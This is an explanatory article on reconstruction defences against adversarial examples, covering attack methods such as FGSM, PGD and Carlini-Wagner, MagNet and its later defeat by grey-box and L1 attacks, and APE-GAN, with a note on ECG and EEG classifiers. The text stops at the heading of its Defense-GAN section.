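# Reconstruction defences against adversarial examples: MagNet, Defense-GAN and medical signal classifiers

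## Adversarial examples and the idea of repairing the input

Reconstruction defences protect a classifier against adversarial examples without changing the classifier. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The defence puts a second model, trained on clean data, in front of the classifier. That model replaces the input with a similar one that it generates, or rejects the input if it cannot generate one close enough. The two best-known designs are MagNet, from 2017, and Defense-GAN, from 2018. Researchers use the term "purification" for removing the alteration with a generative model.

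Electrocardiograms (ECGs) record the heart's electrical activity, and electroencephalograms (EEGs) record the brain's. Classifiers that read these recordings use the kinds of neural network that adversarial examples fool in images, so a small change to a recording could change a diagnosis. A hospital could add a reconstruction defence to its existing classifier, but a repair that makes a recording look ordinary may also remove signs of disease.

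### Measuring a small change

Here, x is a natural input, y is its correct class and f is the classifier. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count an altered input x′ as a valid adversarial example if f misclassifies it and x′ is within distance ε of x. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class, so a person would give x and x′ the same label. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

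A budget means little without the norm that measures it. Let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation. For p of 1 or more, its Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

If an attacker changes the five-sample signal (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0).

- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
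- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest single change: 0.4.

On long inputs, the norms can give very different sizes for the same change. If an attacker moves each of 1,000 samples by 0.01, the L∞ norm is only 0.01, while the L2 norm is about 0.32 and the L1 norm is 10. An L∞ budget of 0.01 therefore allows this change, whereas an L1 budget of 0.01 limits the total change across all samples to 0.01. Most of the experiments below use MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The value of a budget also depends on how the data are scaled. A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 when pixel values run from 0 to 255, which is equivalent to 0.031 when they run from 0 to 1.

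None of these norms matches human perception well. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but defend it because a system that fails there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Resisting norm-bounded attacks does not show that a system would withstand those attackers.

### Three attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss L(x, y) measures how far the classifier's output for input x is from the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction to change each pixel or signal sample to increase the loss fastest.

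The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

so that every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a neural network of the maxout type misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The three researchers explained this by linearity. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results, a perturbation that follows the signs of the weights shifts the total by εmn. With 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the total moves by a full unit although no input has moved by more than a hundredth. The arithmetic is sound for linear models, but whether it explains the behaviour of deep networks is in dispute: *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019)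 found that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and goes on:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Under an L∞ budget, the clip moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD), and it differs from the projection onto clean data that reconstruction defences perform. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would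 do much better.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, instead of the most damaging one within a fixed budget. In its L2 version, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

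Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, the raw score the network produces before converting scores into probabilities. The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed, and the attacker finds a suitable value by binary search. The parameter κ controls how confident the error is. Suppose the target class scores 8 and the next-best class scores 5. With κ = 0, the term h is already at its minimum, so the optimiser shrinks δ instead. With κ = 10, the optimiser can still lower h by widening the target's lead from 3 to 10, which usually requires a larger perturbation.

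Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The earlier attacks had failed because the distilled network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Working from the logits avoids this problem.

These attacks are only in rough order of strength. Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when the attacker alters each one within the budget. For a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened, with an L∞ budget of 8, accuracy was 87.3% with no attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, run for 30 steps with the same budget, left accuracy at 46.8%, slightly higher than under 20-step PGD. An attack's strength also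 depends on how many steps it runs and how many starting points it tries. On a hardened MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

### Transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with different training data or a different design. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker without access to the target can train a similar network, attack that one and use the resulting example against the target.

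Adversarial examples are more likely to transfer to another model when the first model misclassifies them with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tested the resulting examples on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with the attack's confidence parameter, κ, and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, the attack needed κ = 40 to reach that rate. They concluded that any working defence must stop examples from transferring from an undefended model, since otherwise an attacker can ignore the defence. This is a demanding test for a reconstruction defence, because a high-confidence example may still be misclassified after an imperfect repair.

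### What the attacker knows

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assumed that every attacker knows the classifier completely, and grouped attackers by what they know about the defence. A white-box attacker knows everything about the defence, including its parameters. A grey-box attacker knows its design, training data and settings, but not its learned parameters. A black-box attacker knows neither its design nor its parameters.

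Other papers use the same terms differently. For Carlini and colleagues, a black-box attacker has no knowledge of the model, though they may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. MagNet's black-box results assume an attacker who has the full classifier but no details of the defence, so they are not comparable with black-box results elsewhere. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) considered the labels so overloaded that they instead listed each thing the attacker can see.

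Security engineers generally follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay safe even when the attacker knows its algorithm. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key or a fresh random choice, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

The standard for testing a defence is the adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model, including limits such as the budget. Older attacks with default settings are a poor substitute because their designers tuned them to other systems. They can fail because a defence hides or distorts the gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist. Since one successful attack is enough to break a defence, a defender has to show that no attack works.

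Past results support this strictness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were unusable to attackers, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more, although nearly all had been tested by their developers with adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In most cases the defended classifier was no more accurate under attack than a baseline model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of proposed and broken defences.

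### The manifold hypothesis

The case for repairing inputs relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural inputs lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, an MNIST image consists of 784 pixel values, and nearly every possible setting of those values looks like static. Images of real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the size of a loop. If the hypothesis is true, a small perturbation chosen to fool a classifier will probably move the input off the surface, and moving the input back should remove the perturbation.

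Meng and Chen used this picture to give two explanations for classifier errors. Some inputs lie far from the manifold, such as an image with no digit in it, which a digit classifier that cannot refuse must still label as a digit. Others lie close to the manifold, in a region where the classifier generalises badly because its training data didn't cover that region. Meng and Chen therefore proposed rejecting inputs far from the manifold and repairing those close to it.

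Their formal definition, however, assumes that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, because it counts a misclassified input as adversarial only if the input does not occur naturally. The general definition, based on distance and budget, does not require this. An input can be close to x and misclassified, yet still be something that a model of clean data can produce. An ideal repair would leave such an on-manifold adversarial example unchanged.

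No exact description of the manifold is available, so a defence has to learn an approximation of it, and the two classic designs use different tools to do so. MagNet uses autoencoders, both to reject inputs and to repair them. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output. An encoder e turns the input x into an internal representation, often a much shorter one, and a decoder d turns that back into a full-size input, d(e(x)). Training minimises the average distance between x and d(e(x)) over a set of clean examples. The network is designed so that it cannot pass everything through, which forces it to learn the regularities of its training data. Inputs that resemble the training data should therefore come back almost unchanged, and unfamiliar ones should come back altered. The distance between an input and its copy is called the reconstruction error, and it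 is a rough measure of how far the input lies from the manifold.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make new examples using two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short vector of random numbers z, the latent code, into a full-size input G(z). The discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. (The word "adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) After training, the set of all inputs that G can produce, its range, serves as an approximation of the data manifold. A standard GAN has no encoder to map a given input to the latent code that best reproduces it, so Defense-GAN searches for that code by gradient descent.

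### Repairing the input or retraining the classifier

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published defences, sorts most defences into those that train the classifier on adversarial examples, those that detect and reject them, and those that purify the input. Adversarial training is the main alternative to repair. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem in two layers:

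min over θ of the average over (x, y) of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The inner layer is an attack, for which they used PGD, and the outer layer adjusts the classifier to withstand it. The choice of attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and cut their maxout network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD.

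Adversarial training has held up under adaptive attack better than most defences, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) still found hardened CIFAR-10 models 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture. Accuracy under attack has risen from about 46% for Mądry's network to 70.69%, at the same perturbation budget, for the strongest model that *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated. The protection is also mostly limited to the kind of perturbation used in training, so a classifier hardened under one norm may remain weak under another.

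Repairing the input leaves the classifier f unchanged. If g is the reconstructing model, the defended system computes f(g(x)), and g needs only clean training data. In principle, one g can protect many classifiers, and it is not designed around a particular attack. But f(g(x)) is itself a classifier, so a white-box attacker can target the whole system, and Meng and Chen accepted that such an attacker would be very hard to stop. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that purification defences tested without a tailored attack tend to look stronger than they are.

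Meng and Chen considered the two approaches compatible and expected MagNet to benefit from a classifier that was already robust. Athalye and colleagues report one direct test of such a combination. They put PixelDefend, a 2018 defence that repairs images with a generative model, in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but the pair was no more robust than the classifier alone.

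## MagNet: rejecting distant inputs and repairing near ones

In MagNet, one or more detectors decide whether to reject an input, a reformer replaces each accepted input with a reconstruction, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. Meng and Chen built the detectors and the reformer from autoencoders trained only on clean images. The name comes from their comparison of the data manifold to a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron filings but cannot move distant ones.

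Suppose an attacker alters an MNIST image of a 7 so that the classifier labels it a 2, though a person would still see a 7. MagNet's response depends on how far the altered image is from ordinary digits.

### Testing the reconstruction error

The first kind of detector passes the image x through an autoencoder, ae, and measures how much the copy differs from the original:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

MagNet rejects an image if E(x) is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs the autoencoder on held-out clean validation images and decides what share of them the detector may wrongly reject. The threshold is the lowest value that keeps wrong rejections within that share. On MNIST, Meng and Chen allowed each detector a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or at most five of the 5,000 validation images. On CIFAR-10, they allowed this type of detector a rate of 0.5%.

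This calculation uses no adversarial examples, so the threshold does not depend on any particular attack, but the defender also cannot learn from it how many adversarial examples will fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger perturbations through. The right balance depends on the use. A false-alarm rate that is harmless for single photographs could be unworkable in a patient monitor that classifies every heartbeat.

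The choice of norm determines which reconstruction errors a detector weights most heavily. Suppose one reconstruction of a 784-pixel image is off by 0.01 at every pixel, while another is off by 0.5 at four pixels and exact elsewhere. The first error has an L1 norm of 7.84 and an L2 norm of 0.28. The second has an L1 norm of 2 and an L2 norm of 1. An L1 detector is therefore more sensitive to small errors spread over the whole image, and an L2 detector to large errors in a few places. Meng and Chen used one of each on MNIST and only an L1 detector on CIFAR-10.

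MagNet's autoencoders were very small, with three filters in most layers. One of the two MNIST networks halved the image's height and width before restoring them, which forced it to discard detail. The CIFAR-10 networks did not shrink the image, so in principle they could have learned to copy any input unchanged. To discourage this, Meng and Chen added random noise to the training images and trained the networks to recover the clean versions.

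### Comparing the classifier's answers

A small perturbation may cause only a small reconstruction error, so the altered 7 could pass the first test. MagNet's second kind of detector runs the classifier f on both x and ae(x) and compares the two sets of class probabilities. For a clean image, the copy is nearly identical and so are the probabilities. For the altered 7, the autoencoder may remove just enough of the perturbation to change the classifier's answer from 2 back to 7, so the probabilities differ sharply even though the images are nearly the same.

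The detector measures this difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With P = f(x), Q = f(ae(x)) and their average M = ½(P + Q), it is

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σᵢ P(i) log( P(i) / M(i) ) + ½ Σᵢ Q(i) log( Q(i) / M(i) )

where the sums run over the classes. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 if they have no class in common.

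In practice, Meng and Chen ran into a numerical problem. A classifier turns its logits l into probabilities with the softmax function, which exaggerates differences. If one logit is far ahead of the rest, its class gets a probability very close to 1. Reconstruction may cut that lead substantially and still leave the probability close to 1, so the divergence stays near zero. Their remedy was to divide the logits by a temperature T greater than 1:

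softmax(l)ᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

If a two-class classifier's leading logit is ahead by 20 before reconstruction and by 10 afterwards, then at T = 1 both probabilities for the leading class exceed 0.9999, and the divergence is about 0.00002. At T = 10, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence is about 0.018, roughly a thousand times larger.

In Meng and Chen's tests, low temperatures worked better on adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with low confidence, and high temperatures worked better on those it misclassified with high confidence. They therefore used two of these detectors on CIFAR-10, with T = 10 and T = 40, and allowed each a false-positive rate of 1%. They omitted them on MNIST because the reconstruction-error detectors seemed sufficient.

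### Passing on the reconstruction

If no detector rejects the altered 7, the reformer computes ae(x) and gives the classifier only this copy. A good reformer should leave the classifier's answers on clean images unchanged and move adversarial examples close to clean ones. Meng and Chen also considered a simpler reformer that adds random noise to mask the perturbation. They preferred an autoencoder because it has learned what clean images look like, while noise disturbs both clean and altered images.

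The reformer does not have to restore the original exactly, but any perturbation it leaves behind can still cause misclassification. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, a 2025 paper on a similar defence, describes an error amplification effect, in which leftover perturbation grows as it passes through a network's upper layers. A classifier can therefore mislabel a copy that is very close to the clean image, pixel by pixel.

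The detectors and the reformer are meant to complement each other as perturbations grow, which they usually do when the confidence parameter κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack is raised. The reformer can usually repair inputs made at low κ, which stay near the manifold, and the detectors usually catch those made at high κ, which lie further away. At intermediate κ, the reformer is less effective and the detectors are not yet reliable. Meng and Chen saw the resulting dip in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and called it a window of opportunity for the attacker, though accuracy stayed above 80% at every confidence level.

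### Picking an autoencoder at random

MagNet does not stop a white-box attacker. When Meng and Chen gave the Carlini-Wagner attack full access to the reformer, every adversarial example it produced succeeded. They argued that any defence would face the same problem, because a classifier with almost no adversarial examples would have to agree with human judgement on almost every unnatural input. They saw no sign that anyone could build such a classifier soon.

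To defend against a grey-box attacker, who knows everything except the defence's learned parameters, MagNet borrows the idea of a secret key from cryptography. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each session, each test set or even each input. If an adversarial example made for one autoencoder rarely works on another, the attacker has to find an input that fools all of them.

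Separately trained networks might turn out too much alike, so Meng and Chen trained the n autoencoders together with a penalty for resemblance:

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE( aeᵢ(x), (1/n) Σⱼ aeⱼ(x) )

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between two images. The first sum is the usual training loss, which is small when every autoencoder copies its input well. The second sum measures how far each copy lies from the average of all n copies. It is subtracted, so the loss falls as the copies spread apart. A larger constant α gives more varied autoencoders that copy less accurately. In the experiment, eight autoencoders of identical design trained independently for three passes through the data, then trained for ten more with this loss at α = 0.2.

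### The reported results

MagNet reduced the classifiers' accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 error rate rose by about two fifths, from 9.4% to 13.2%, although Meng and Chen described both losses of accuracy as small.

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on ten attacks for each data set in what they called a black-box setting, where the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. On MNIST, accuracy was above 99% for nine of the ten attacks and 92.0% for the other, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 100%. It was 93.7% for the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

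Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as handled correctly if MagNet either rejected it or gave it the right label. MagNet could therefore score 99.9% on CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM but only 86.8% on clean ones. The measure is reasonable for a system that can reject inputs, but it is more lenient than accuracy under attack for a classifier that must label every input.

Several of the MNIST attacks were also weak. The FGSM attacks had budgets of only 0.005 and 0.010, far below the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. At 0.005, the undefended classifier was still 96.8% accurate, so MagNet had few errors to correct. Meng and Chen wrote that they could not rule out that MagNet did well only because existing attacks were too weak.

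The grey-box test of MagNet used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on CIFAR-10 and eight autoencoders, labelled A to H. When the attacker had prepared for the same autoencoder that MagNet used, accuracy was essentially 0%. For any other pairing, it was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When MagNet picked one of the eight at random, accuracy was a little over 80%, which is the source of the claim that diversity raises accuracy from 0% to 80%.

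That figure comes almost entirely from the odds of guessing the right autoencoder. An attacker who prepares for one of the eight guesses wrong seven times in eight, and a wrong guess fails about 92% of the time. Seven eighths of 92% is about 81%. The experiment shows that examples made for one autoencoder seldom fool another. It did not include an attacker who tries to fool all eight at once, although Meng and Chen had named this as the obvious next step.

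The test also favoured the defence by using low-confidence adversarial examples. The original Carlini-Wagner attack handles only one network, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and attacked the reformer alone. They set κ to 0 because high-confidence examples would have been unfair to a system without detectors. But earlier work had shown that transfer between models improves as κ rises, so this choice made the attack least likely to transfer from one autoencoder to another.

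### The grey-box defeat

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet without access to the parameters of the defender's 16 autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own as substitutes, then searched for a single input that would get past all 32.

Let Rⱼ be the j-th substitute reformer, Dⱼ(x′) the score that the j-th substitute detector gives to the altered input x′, and τⱼ that detector's threshold. For a target class t, the attacker minimises

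‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( max over i ≠ t of Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is the Carlini-Wagner loss from the original attack, computed on the logits Z after each substitute reformer has repaired the input. It stops falling once the target class leads by κ for every reformer. The third term penalises the input for each detector that would reject it, and is zero once every score is below its threshold. All three terms are differentiable, so the attacker can use gradient descent to optimise against the reformers and detectors together. The attacker finds the constants c and d by binary search.

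Carlini and Wagner allowed for differences between their copies and the real defence. They set their detectors to reject 1% of clean images, whereas the defender's rejected only 0.1%, so an input that passed the stricter copies was likely to pass the real ones. They also set κ to 1 so that the target class would win by a small lead. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. They did not tune these settings and expected that doing so would make the perturbations even smaller.

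The table gives their results for the first 1,000 test images of each data set, with a random wrong class as the target for each image. Distortion is the mean L2 norm of the perturbation.

| Data set | Classifier | Attack success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | with MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | with MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

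MagNet did make attacks slightly harder, since the perturbations had to be 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 perturbations were tiny. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, an L2 distortion of 0.45 changes each value by about 0.008, or two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. These attacks were also targeted, which is harder than the untargeted attacks Meng and Chen used, so an attacker who would accept any wrong answer should need even less distortion.

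The public MagNet code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it from the published description. An error in their version could have weakened the defence, though they had almost the same success on MNIST, where they used the original code.

### Why secrecy and random choice failed

The comparison with cryptography was the weak point. Meng and Chen had said that a secret key protects a cipher only if no attack is better than trying every key and trying them all is infeasible. A key with one wrong digit is useless against a good cipher, but an autoencoder with the wrong parameters is still very useful to an attacker because it does nearly the same thing as the right one. All the autoencoders learn from the same images to produce the same outputs, and they must agree closely on clean inputs to preserve the classifier's accuracy. The diversity penalty can therefore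 make them differ only as far as accurate copying allows.

Attacking many copies together takes advantage of this similarity. An input made for one autoencoder may exploit a quirk of that network, which explains why accuracy was above 90% when the attacker guessed wrong. An input that fools 32 of them at once has to exploit something they share, which the defender's autoencoders probably have too. Adding more substitutes makes the attack more likely to work on a new autoencoder, just as adding training examples makes a classifier more likely to work on a new input.

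Later work measured how quickly extra substitutes help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, built targeted adversarial examples against sets of 1 to 64 image classifiers and tried them on classifiers outside the set. The success rate followed the rule

success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of substitutes, α here depends on the design of the target model, and C depends on details such as the target class. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The rule also held for four defences that clean up the input first, even though all the substitutes were ordinary classifiers without any such defence.

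Secrecy can still offer some protection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that the success rate of attacks on a Google file-type classifier fell from 90% to 35% when the attacker had only one retrained copy. Extra copies narrowed that gap, and a purpose-built defence protected the system better than retraining did.

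Choosing an autoencoder at random adds little protection if one input fools them all. It also helps an attacker who can resubmit an input that works only some of the time, whereas a fixed autoencoder would give the same answer every time. As Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, a randomised classifier that labels an input correctly with probability p on each try gets all of N independent tries right with probability pᴺ. Suppose that an adversarial example fools exactly one of MagNet's eight autoencoders and MagNet draws a new one for each submission. MagNet labels it correctly on one try with probability 7/8, or 87.5%, on all of ten tries with probability 26%, and on all of twenty with probability 7%.

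Lucas and colleagues also removed the randomness from three later defences by fixing the noise that each one adds. Two remained about as robust as before. The third, which uses a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67% accuracy under attack, but alternating between three fixed noise patterns restored it to 88%. They concluded that most of the protection came from the repair step, not from unpredictability.

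There is, however, a theoretical argument in favour of randomising. According to a 2020 result by Pinot and colleagues, if an attacker must commit to a fixed strategy, some randomised classifier can do better than any deterministic one. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested a defence that Pinot's team had built on this result, which picks one of several classifiers at random. An attack designed for such ensembles showed that their reported gains gave a false sense of security. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) still treated it as an open question when randomising helps and which probabilities to use.

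Randomness forces attackers who can see only the system's output scores to repeat queries and average the results to cancel it out. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. It succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and about 70% against two others. The paper's new defence held up better, and a wider range of random values forced the attacker to make more queries.

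Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone who claims grey-box security use a stricter test, which is to build a copy of the complete defence, attack the copy and see whether the resulting adversarial examples also fool the original. An attacker can do much better than attacking the bare classifier, even without knowing the exact parameters.

### An attack made without knowledge of MagNet

The grey-box attack left MagNet's black-box results standing, because Carlini and Wagner had relied on knowing that the defence used autoencoders. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker does not need even this. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

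‖x′ − x‖₂² + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + c · h(x′)

h is the loss that rewards misclassification, and β is the weight of the L1 term. With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. When β is positive, the attack ends every step by adjusting each pixel. It restores the pixel's original value if the total change is no larger than β, and otherwise shrinks the change by β. At β = 0.1, for example, a change of 0.04 disappears and a change of 0.30 becomes 0.20. The resulting perturbation is concentrated on the pixels that most affect the classifier's output, and the rest are unchanged.

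Lu and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier and then gave the altered images to the same classifier with MagNet in front of it. On MNIST, about 90% of the EAD examples got past MagNet, compared with 10% for the best Carlini-Wagner setting. On CIFAR-10, the figures were about 80% and 52%.

*On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) gives the results for each confidence level. The table below shows the percentage of adversarial examples that MagNet either rejected or labelled correctly, with β = 0.1 for EAD.

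| Confidence κ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 91.5 | 11.7 | 50.3 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 91.4 | 12.1 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
| 30 | 96.2 | 22.5 | 62.9 | 38.4 |
| 40 | 98.5 | 33.1 | 72.3 | 45.3 |

The dip that Meng and Chen saw at medium confidence appears in every column. On CIFAR-10 it is deep even for the Carlini-Wagner attack, where MagNet stopped only about half of the examples, although Meng and Chen had reported more than 80% at every confidence level. Lu and colleagues said they could not reproduce the original results despite using the published model and training settings. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 86.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 90.6% for Meng and Chen's, which may explain part of the gap.

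In Lu and colleagues' most successful settings, EAD made larger perturbations than Carlini-Wagner, with a mean L2 norm of about 2.8 compared with 1.5 on MNIST, and 0.8 compared with 0.13 on CIFAR-10. Some of EAD's advantage may therefore come from larger changes. But size alone cannot explain it, because when a Carlini-Wagner attacker raises κ and accepts larger perturbations, the detectors begin to reject the perturbed inputs and the attack soon does worse.

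Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet. Adding two Jensen-Shannon detectors to the MNIST version lowered EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to 97.8%. Giving the autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of three improved MagNet's results against the Carlini-Wagner attack but made it more vulnerable to EAD. EAD's best success rate rose to 94.3% on MNIST and from 79.8% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10. This may be because a more capable autoencoder copies sharp local changes more faithfully, including those an attacker added. Training the autoencoders with an L1 loss did not help.

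Hsu and colleagues proposed another detector, which estimates how much information the classifier's outputs for an input and its reconstruction share. On MNIST, it raised the proportion of EAD examples that MagNet stopped at κ = 15 from 9.7% to 41.8%. On CIFAR-10, it added at most 3.8 percentage points. They suspected that the detector was limited by the generative model used for the estimate, which produced much poorer images for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

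Despite these results, MagNet became a common point of comparison, beginning with the Defense-GAN paper in 2018. The MagNet entry in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, a 2025 review, still repeats the original claims of effectiveness in black-box and grey-box settings. However, *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) tested MagNet's detection on 13 kinds of altered CIFAR-10 image. Its accuracy in telling clean and altered images apart ranged from 44.4% to 81.0%, and was worse than chance on seven of the 13. Some of these alterations, such as blurring and rotation, are not the small perturbations MagNet was designed for. Detection accuracy also does not reflect any images that the reformer would have repaired. Even so, accuracy was only 56.7% on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which MagNet was supposed to stop.

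### APE-GAN

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, proposed a similar repair step that uses a generative adversarial network instead of an autoencoder. An ordinary GAN generator starts from a short latent code, but APE-GAN's generator takes the altered image itself and outputs a cleaned version. Unlike MagNet, it learns from adversarial examples. Shen and colleagues made these with FGSM and trained the generator to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

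0.7 × (mean squared error between the cleaned image and the original) + 0.3 × (loss for failing to fool the discriminator)

The first part keeps the output close to the original image, and the second makes it look natural. Meanwhile, the discriminator learns to distinguish cleaned images from originals.

The reported results were strong, including against attacks not used in training. On Carlini-Wagner L2 examples, the classifier's error rate fell from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10. The error rate on clean images rose by only 0.4 percentage points in each case. Protection weakened when perturbations were larger than those in training. On MNIST, the generator was trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3, and the error rate rose from 2.8% at that ε to 21.0% at ε = 0.4.

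Shen and colleagues described their setting as white-box, but their attacks targeted the classifier without the generator in front of it. Carlini and Wagner included the generator in the attack and changed nothing else. They succeeded on every image, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. They did not need substitute models here because they had full knowledge of the defence.

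They then found that the adversarial examples were on average 4.3 from the original images, while the generator's reconstructions of them were 5.8 away. The attack had worked against the generator as well as the classifier, so reconstruction enlarged the perturbation instead of removing it. In some images, faint lines that the attacker had added were darker after reconstruction.

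## Defense-GAN: searching a generator for the closest clean input

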